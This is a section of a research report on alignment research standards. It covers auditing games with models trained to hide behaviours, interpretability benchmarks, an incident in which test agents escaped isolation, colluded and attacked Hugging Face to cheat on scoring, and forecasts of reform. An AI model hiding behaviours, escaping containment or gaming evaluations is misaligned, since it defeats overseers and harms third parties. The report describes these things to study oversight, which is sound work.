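In each of the older fields, something made it harder to keep using the old methods. Economists had LaLonde's comparison of their estimates with a trial's results, and a government office that wanted usable estimates. Medical researchers had the paroxetine lawsuit and a rule that eleven journals agreed on, and geneticists had a cheap DNA chip. Alignment research now has a rough counterpart to each, though some are much further along than others.

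### A contest with a known answer

LaLonde could test the standard methods because a randomised trial had already supplied the answer. Interpretability researchers seldom know the right answer, so some create test cases where they do. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team tries to find it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams succeeded. Once people know the answer, they can't play the same game again, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators.

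*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
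| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model made to write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's answer written for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

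The three best methods need no access to a model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained harder against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. In one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, up from 1, but in 15 with each of two prompting methods. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, now outdated model that often failed to use good evidence from the tools. A stronger investigator might get more out of them.

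Other contests test whether a method can find a known circuit. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose a circuit and trained a network to use it to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. A slow method that measures each connection's effect exactly scored 0.28.

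That last result should worry anyone who judges circuits by whether they reproduce a model's answers. On GPT-2, the exact method scored best on that standard measure, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The two results come from different networks, and the team ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. Still, the pattern resembles LaLonde's finding that a wrong model can pass the standard check. In a separate part of the benchmark, which tested methods for locating concepts inside a model, sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

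An open contest on this benchmark followed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or discarded components with unstable effects. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that a single circuit search gives unstable results, and it suggests that a shared test can reward more careful methods.

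### Whether planted answers are realistic

A planted behaviour, however, may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used different methods to train small models to show the same odd behaviour about equally often. It then tested several auditing tools, including the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating one of these. No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to audit, so a tool's score on one set of planted behaviours is a poor guide to its score on another.

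Planted circuits, which are known by construction, have a similar problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls them the clearest source of right answers for testing, but *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that earlier versions were unrealistic. Its alternative is to train a behaviour into a chosen set of components inside a real language model, so researchers know roughly where the circuit must be, but not exactly which components it uses.

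LaLonde's test used an experiment on a real programme. Its closest counterpart is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used experiments on behaviour that models already had rather than on planted behaviour. An AI agent looked for strange answers, then edited the prompt and reran it to see whether the behaviour went away. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error.

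Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI models, from three companies, to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The models saw the conversation, either alone or with access to one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions of any company's models. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

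They attribute this to training in a narrow behaviour, which leaves unusual traces in a model's activity that a tool can find without explaining the behaviour. A natural behaviour usually depends on something ordinary in the prompt. The test has limits, since the tools could only read the model's activity, and anyone who can edit the prompt can predict the outcome without a tool. Developers want these tools for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. The tools are hard to trust on such questions if they fail on ones that researchers can check.

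This is the most advanced of the five triggers. Investigating one behaviour costs a dollar or two, so researchers could repeat the contest on every new model. But entry is voluntary, which could block the shift. An interpretability team can publish a new tool without testing it on natural behaviours, or choose the planted behaviours on which the tool does best. The right response is also less obvious than it was after LaLonde's result, which showed a need for more trials. The winning methods here were forms of prompting, so developers might rely less on interpretability without asking its researchers for better evidence.

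### A public failure

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

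Faults in the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. According to METR, some tasks were impossible by mistake. Evaluation researchers already knew that broken tasks distort scores, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. Here the broken tasks also gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way around the rules.

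Within weeks, OpenAI changed how it runs evaluations. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. It also isolated test environments more strictly and is training models to report a broken task or stop safely. If responders to the most severe alerts can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

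As in medicine in 2004, a replacement was ready. OpenAI already had the monitoring system but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These changes make evaluations safer to run but do little to establish what their results prove. OpenAI's account does not commit it to publishing every safety test, stating a passing standard in advance or reporting how uncertain a result is.

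The investigation itself was a more promising development. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents and its own response, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some editorial decisions.

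A commenter on the forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggested that the law should require such access for serious incidents. METR also wants more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

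### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek) gives this reply some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations.

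The allegation that matters most for standards of evidence is about disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on this allegation. If it is true, the public record of test incidents is incomplete in the same way as the record of antidepressant trials was before 2004.

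AI developers have no registry for safety tests like the one the medical editors could use. The suit could still lead to one, since California wants court orders that change how OpenAI operates, but it could also end in a cybersecurity settlement that doesn't change how tests are reported. Fines alone may not change much. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

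### Laws that require safety evidence

Governments are starting to seek evidence about AI safety, as the US Department of Labor sought evidence from labour economics. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Rule | What it requires of large developers | What it sets as good evidence |
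|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No fixed standard |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No fixed standard |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends largely on what auditors accept |
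| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose whether to sign | Assessment and reduction of the most serious risks, including through model evaluations | Evaluations should be valid and reproducible |

The EU code comes closest to a standard of proof. It calls for internal validity, meaning that a test's result reflects what the test is meant to measure rather than a flaw in the set-up; external validity, meaning that the result carries over to real use; and reproducibility. These are the right qualities, but the code doesn't set a threshold for meeting them. For example, it doesn't specify how many trials without misbehaviour a developer needs before calling the misbehaviour rare.

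The main risk is that these duties produce documents without improving the evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. OpenAI said that its existing safety framework remained the foundation, so the new document largely translates current practice into legal terms. It lists model evaluations, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses and expert consultation among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. A company could consult all of these and still base its conclusion on a weak test.

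One advantage of published frameworks is that outsiders can compare them with what a company does. California's case against the company OpenAI depends partly on the gap between OpenAI's public statements and its conduct. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. If a respected body published a standard for safety evaluations, developers would have to say how they applied it, without any new law.

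Illinois's audits could do more, because an auditor can refuse to sign. But if auditors only check that a developer followed its own framework, developers with vague frameworks will pass most easily. The developer may also choose and pay the auditor, who would then have a reason to be lenient. The gaps in compliance with the US law on reporting the results of clinical trials suggest that enforcement will matter as much as the law's wording.

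### Conference rules

A conference can reject a paper, so it has some of the power the medical editors used. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. It isn't clear how much the checklist contributed, because the policy arrived at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common. Only about a third of reviewers said authors' answers to the checklist had helped them.

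The checklist seems to have worked less well for statistics. For more than a third of submissions in 2019, authors answered that error bars didn't apply to their results. The current version still lets authors answer "no" to its questions if they give a reason. This helps explain why so few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty, even though the papers came from leading conferences. Reviewers can easily see whether a paper links to code, but judging whether its error bars are the right ones takes more thought.

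Conferences can change their rules quickly under pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. The rules, explained in the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit authors to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

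STOC's rules show that a respected venue can impose new duties on every author in a single year. Nobody yet knows whether the rules improve the papers. They also wouldn't prevent missing controls, since an author can fully understand a paper that lacks a null control. A comparable rule for interpretability could require authors to report every method's result on a network with random weights, or explain why that control doesn't apply.

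The first obstacle is reviewers' time. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). The experts in that study needed an average of 2.2 hours to check one piece of interpretability research, including its code. At that rate, checking every submission once would take about 47,000 hours. The second obstacle is that companies can bypass conferences. A conference rule would therefore affect them mainly through employees who want academic recognition, unless journalists, customers and governments also began to distrust work that didn't meet it.

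### Cheap checking by AI

AI could make research cheaper to check, much as the DNA chip made genome-wide studies cheaper to run. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and tests whether the findings carry over to new cases. They tried it on 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and it reported 51 more.

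One study reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72, because the AI agent behind the study had calculated the figure from only some of its examples. A reviewer who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect this. When the researchers stopped the system from running code, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

Human reviewers had independently found 57% of the 118 problems the system reported. The other 51 could be real faults that people missed or false alarms. Experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests the faults are real, but the experts were three of the paper's authors. Only one of them reviewed each study, so the human list was probably incomplete. The system also ran three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which increases both real findings and false alarms.

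Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked an AI system to test claims from 16 papers. The system had to design the experiments itself, without seeing the papers or their code. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% for data use, design, execution and analysis, well above two other AI systems. It scored lower on safety topics, at 67%. These scores measure how soundly the system worked, not how many of the 16 claims replicated.

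In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. This suggests that an agent can run experiments competently and still draw conclusions that an expert won't accept, though the study covers only two cases, and checking a stated claim is easier than answering an open question. A replication by AI would therefore need human review before anyone used it to discredit a paper.

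Cheap checking by agents is already practical for finding errors in code and results that don't reproduce. It could also make null controls routine, because an agent that can rerun a study can usually rerun it on a randomised network. Agents help less when researchers keep their code, data or model private, as companies often do. Authors could also use the same agents to produce more papers, or to polish weak ones until they pass an automatic check. Authors can ignore a critical report unless an editor, funder or auditor makes them answer it. Conferences could fairly easily prevent this by running a checker on every submission that includes code and sending its report to both authors and reviewers.

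## How likely a comparable shift is

Researchers will probably make at least one stricter standard a real requirement by the end of 2031, but most likely one that takes little effort, such as reporting error bars on test scores. The standards that would do most to test companies' safety claims are much less likely to become requirements. The probabilities here are this report's own judgement. Researchers have published many proposals for stricter standards, but apparently no dated forecasts of whether their colleagues will adopt them.

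### What would count

A comparable shift has happened when more than half of new papers in a field's main venues meet a named standard, and reviewers or readers routinely reject or discount work that doesn't. Four standards matter most here:

1. **Controls or baselines:** an interpretability paper tests its main claim against a null control, such as a random network, or against a simple method, such as a plain probe.
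2. **Uncertainty estimates:** a published evaluation gives a labelled interval for its main results.
3. **Advance specification:** a developer that bases a safety decision on a test fixes the test's size, method and passing standard before running it.
4. **Independent replication:** an outside group repeats the test behind a major safety claim and publishes what it found.

For controls and uncertainty estimates, the main venues are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the largest machine-learning conferences. Advance specification and replication mostly concern companies, so for these the count covers the safety claims that leading developers make when they release a model. Auditors and regulators would be among the readers who might discount a weak claim.

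This is a demanding definition. Human genetics met it in about five years and applied microeconomics in roughly thirty. Psychology hasn't met it yet.

### How common the standards are today

Nobody seems to have measured any of the four exactly, but several reviews come close. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, all from the three conferences. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results into one database. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a checklist for tests of chemical and biological risks.

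| Standard | Closest available figures |
|---|---|
| Controls or baselines | None for null controls. 74% of papers claim a comparison with existing methods (Moshkovitz and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty estimates | 16% of benchmark papers (Bean and colleagues). One of three developers gave a labelled interval on a virology test that all three used (Reed and colleagues) |
| Advance specification | None of 635 benchmarks has a preregistration link in the database (Reuel and colleagues). None of three developers stated what result would overturn its conclusions (Reed and colleagues) |
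| Independent replication | None for safety claims. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party has reported a score (Reuel and colleagues) |

The 74% figure is probably too high for the standard defined here, because an existing method can be as unreliable as the new one. It also counts what papers claim, and the AI model's answers matched the researchers' own in only 22 of 25 checks. Stricter practices look rare. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) found no section setting out the assumptions behind a causal claim in any of the 30 interpretability papers they examined. They chose the papers deliberately and coded them mainly from abstracts, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

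The figure for uncertainty estimates comes from papers published up to 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report scores without confidence intervals. These intervals are very important in tests of AI agents. Most papers report an agent's score from only one run, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked.

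In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The zero in the table is consistent with that, though there may be plans that the database doesn't record.

The replication figure needs careful interpretation. On public safety benchmarks, the only reported score usually comes from an outsider, and developers are the sole source in 0.8% of cases. But major safety claims often depend on private tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. However, key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted, and outsiders can't reproduce the safety results.

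### A starting point from the older fields

Of the four older reforms, only the one in genetics met the definition within five years. Those four are famous partly because they succeeded, so a fair estimate should include failures. Cohen's 1962 warning about small samples had little effect for decades, and the 2008 financial crisis did little to change how macroeconomists judge evidence. Including these two makes it one success in six, or 17%. Other failed reforms have probably been forgotten, so 15% is a reasonable starting point for the five years to the end of 2031.

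The next step is to adjust for how alignment research differs from other fields. Adjustments are easier to combine as odds, because each one multiplies the odds by a factor, such as 2 if it doubles them or 0.5 if it halves them. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18.

| | Controls or baselines | Uncertainty estimates | Advance specification | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
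| Starting odds | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| How common it is today | × 3 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Experiments are cheap to rerun | × 2 | × 2 | × 0.75 | × 2 |
| Models soon go out of date | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Who could enforce it | × 0.5 | × 0.75 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| Developers control the evidence | × 1 | × 0.75 | × 0.5 | × 0.3 |
| Much of the work is exploratory | × 0.75 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
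| AI does more of the research | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Final odds | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Probability by the end of 2031 | 37% | 44% | 9% | 7% |

The factors are rough guesses, but writing them down lets a reader replace any of them and recalculate. For instance, someone who thinks AI will make no difference to replication would change the last factor from 2 to 1 and get about 4%.

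Cheap experiments help with three of the standards but slightly hurt advance specification, because researchers can also cheaply run secret trials before writing their plan. Outsiders can prevent this by writing the plan before the model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment whose designers registered the data, settings and exclusion rules in March 2026, then ran it on six models released afterwards. A plan written this way also stays useful when models change, so model turnover lowers the odds of adoption only for replication.

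Enforcement is the hardest factor to judge. Interpretability research still has no gatekeeper, and conferences are lenient about error bars. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so one law could cover most of those companies. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could easily ask for a dated test plan, but to rerun the test they would need access that the developer may refuse.

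AI agents should make every standard easier to meet, and they can also measure adoption. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) had two AI models examine 40 technical reports on open language models, while a script checked that all their quotations were real. But a third model had to settle 33 of the 73 claims about new designs, so such counts need human spot checks.

Agents are less reliable as replicators. According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent called Faraday replicated claims from some papers but failed on several that its makers are confident were sound. The factor of 2 for replication assumes that agents' reliability at this task will improve well before 2031.

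### The forecast

If the chance of a shift were the same every year, the table would imply probabilities of 17%, 21%, 4% and 3% by the end of 2028. About half of each figure is more realistic, because each conference will be held only twice more before then, a new rule takes time to change what authors do, and the Illinois audits will barely have begun.

The ranges below come from halving and doubling the final odds. Researchers may also adopt a standard in form only. This means most papers or safety claims appear to meet the standard, but either the work behind most of them is inadequate or researchers face no penalty for omitting that work.

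| Standard | Shift by end of 2028 | Shift by end of 2031 | Form only at end of 2031 | Neither at end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls or baselines | 8% (4–16%) | 35% (25–55%) | 45% | 20% |
| Uncertainty estimates | 10% (5–18%) | 45% (30–60%) | 40% | 15% |
| Advance specification | 2% (1–4%) | 10% (5–17%) | 35% | 55% |
| Independent replication | 1% (1–3%) | 7% (4–14%) | 20% | 73% |

The chance of at least one shift by the end of 2031 is about 55%. It would be higher if the four shifts were independent, but one conference rule or law could cause several of them, and a lack of enforcement could prevent them all. The chance of all four by then is perhaps 2%.

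The 2031 estimate for interpretability depends heavily on the standard accepting either a null control or a simple baseline. If the standard required a null control, the estimate would fall to around 15%.

### Why it could happen sooner

Individual researchers have already shown that strict methods are practical. Gringras, working alone, preregistered a study of six leading models and scored 60,112 of their answers. Changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved most of the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, so a developer could gain that much by choosing the format after seeing results. One set of registered questions was meant to test whether models flatter the user but didn't, so Gringras filed an addendum with new ones. Readers can see the change because the original plan was public.

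Software can enforce a plan with almost no effort. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes evaluation plans locked before data collection. Whenever someone changes the project's files, a program compares each plan with a digital fingerprint of the original. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) lists the written predictions that turned out wrong. Psychology papers rarely did this before preregistration.

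A conference could spread these habits quickly. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that ICML, ICLR and a leading language-processing conference adopted earlier NeurIPS rules on reproducibility and ethics. They want NeurIPS to require authors to share the evidence behind safety claims, publicly or with confidential reviewers. Authors who can do neither could still describe their results, but couldn't use them to argue that a model is safe to release.

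Governments are also taking an interest in how AI is evaluated. In *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST announces guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to repeat their work where feasible. If NeurIPS adopted a strict rule in 2027 and auditors relied on the official guidance, uncertainty estimates could become a real requirement by the end of 2028.

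### Why it might not happen at all

Practice doesn't seem to be improving by itself. Türkoğlu found that only 19 of 73 claims about new model designs came with a controlled test, with no clear trend since 2020. The shares that Moshkovitz and colleagues measured also differed little between conferences. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), independent replications are uncommon in AI and the incentives to overturn published results are weak.

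Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest to a published prediction. They think researchers are unlikely to agree on foundations just by inventing more methods. Other AI researchers managed without much theory because they could see their models getting better, whereas explainability researchers have no clear measure of progress. Contests with known answers could provide one if enough researchers entered.

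Good reporting habits can also weaken when a field adopts new kinds of test. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on newer agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. The gap is consistent with a field having to relearn good reporting each time the technology changes, but it is only suggestive, because one person did all the scoring and agent tests have more to describe.

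Money is a further obstacle. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks whose papers gave no confidence intervals, and attributes this to the cost of running agents. Cost is a weak reason to omit the simplest interval, which measures how much the score depends on the choice of tasks and so needs no extra runs. Companies have a stronger reason to omit intervals, because an interval can show that a model's advertised lead is too small to distinguish from chance. Tests also remain hard to compare without a common gatekeeper. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and finds no shared way of defining what they measure.

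### Standards in form only

The NeurIPS checklist is already a standard of this kind. According to the version in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the conference will reject papers without the checklist before review. But according to the copy in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), answering "no" to a question is generally "not grounds for rejection". *LPS-Bench* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark, answers "no" on error bars and explains that it reports no intervals or significance tests. The answer is honest, but readers still don't know how precise the results are.

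Error bars can also mislead. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal writes that companies have begun to show error bars more often, but that most cover only one standard error and many aren't clearly labeled. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on 500 tasks. Bars of one standard error, 78.2–81.8% and 82.4–85.6%, don't overlap, so the second model looks clearly better. But the 95% confidence intervals, 76.5–83.5% and 80.8–87.2%, overlap a good deal.

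Advance specification is even easier to imitate, as psychology's vague preregistrations showed. A developer could publish a dated plan that promises "appropriate testing" but sets no passing standard. A company could imitate replication by inviting outsiders to read its results without letting them run anything. The checklist that Reed and colleagues used tries to prevent such imitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) explains that its designers wanted informative reporting to be the only way to meet it, and that they had five people score two real reports to find unclear rules. However, developers don't have to use the checklist.

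### Signs to watch

Each sign below would justify roughly doubling or halving the odds for 2031. For uncertainty estimates, that would move the probability from 45% to about 62% or 29%.

| Standard | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Controls or baselines | By 2028, one of the three conferences requires a null control or an explanation for leaving it out, or over 25% of a random sample of 100 interpretability papers include one | By the end of 2028, no conference has such a rule and under 10% of papers include a null control |
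| Uncertainty estimates | Over 35% of benchmark papers from 2027 give intervals, or four of the five largest developers label theirs clearly | The share for 2027 is still below 20% |
| Advance specification | Two of the five largest developers publish dated plans with passing standards before a release, or an Illinois auditor rejects a test that had none | By the end of 2029, no published audit has discussed when the developer set its passing standards |
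| Independent replication | Outsiders rerun a main safety test for at least a quarter of major releases in a year, and publish the results without the developer's approval | Outsiders do so for under 5% of releases, or a large developer withdraws access it used to give |

A high adoption rate should raise these estimates only if the work behind it is sound. Independent experts could check this by examining 50 randomly chosen cases that appear to meet a standard. If fewer than half are adequate, or if reviewers seldom object when the required work is missing, the odds of adoption in form only should rise.
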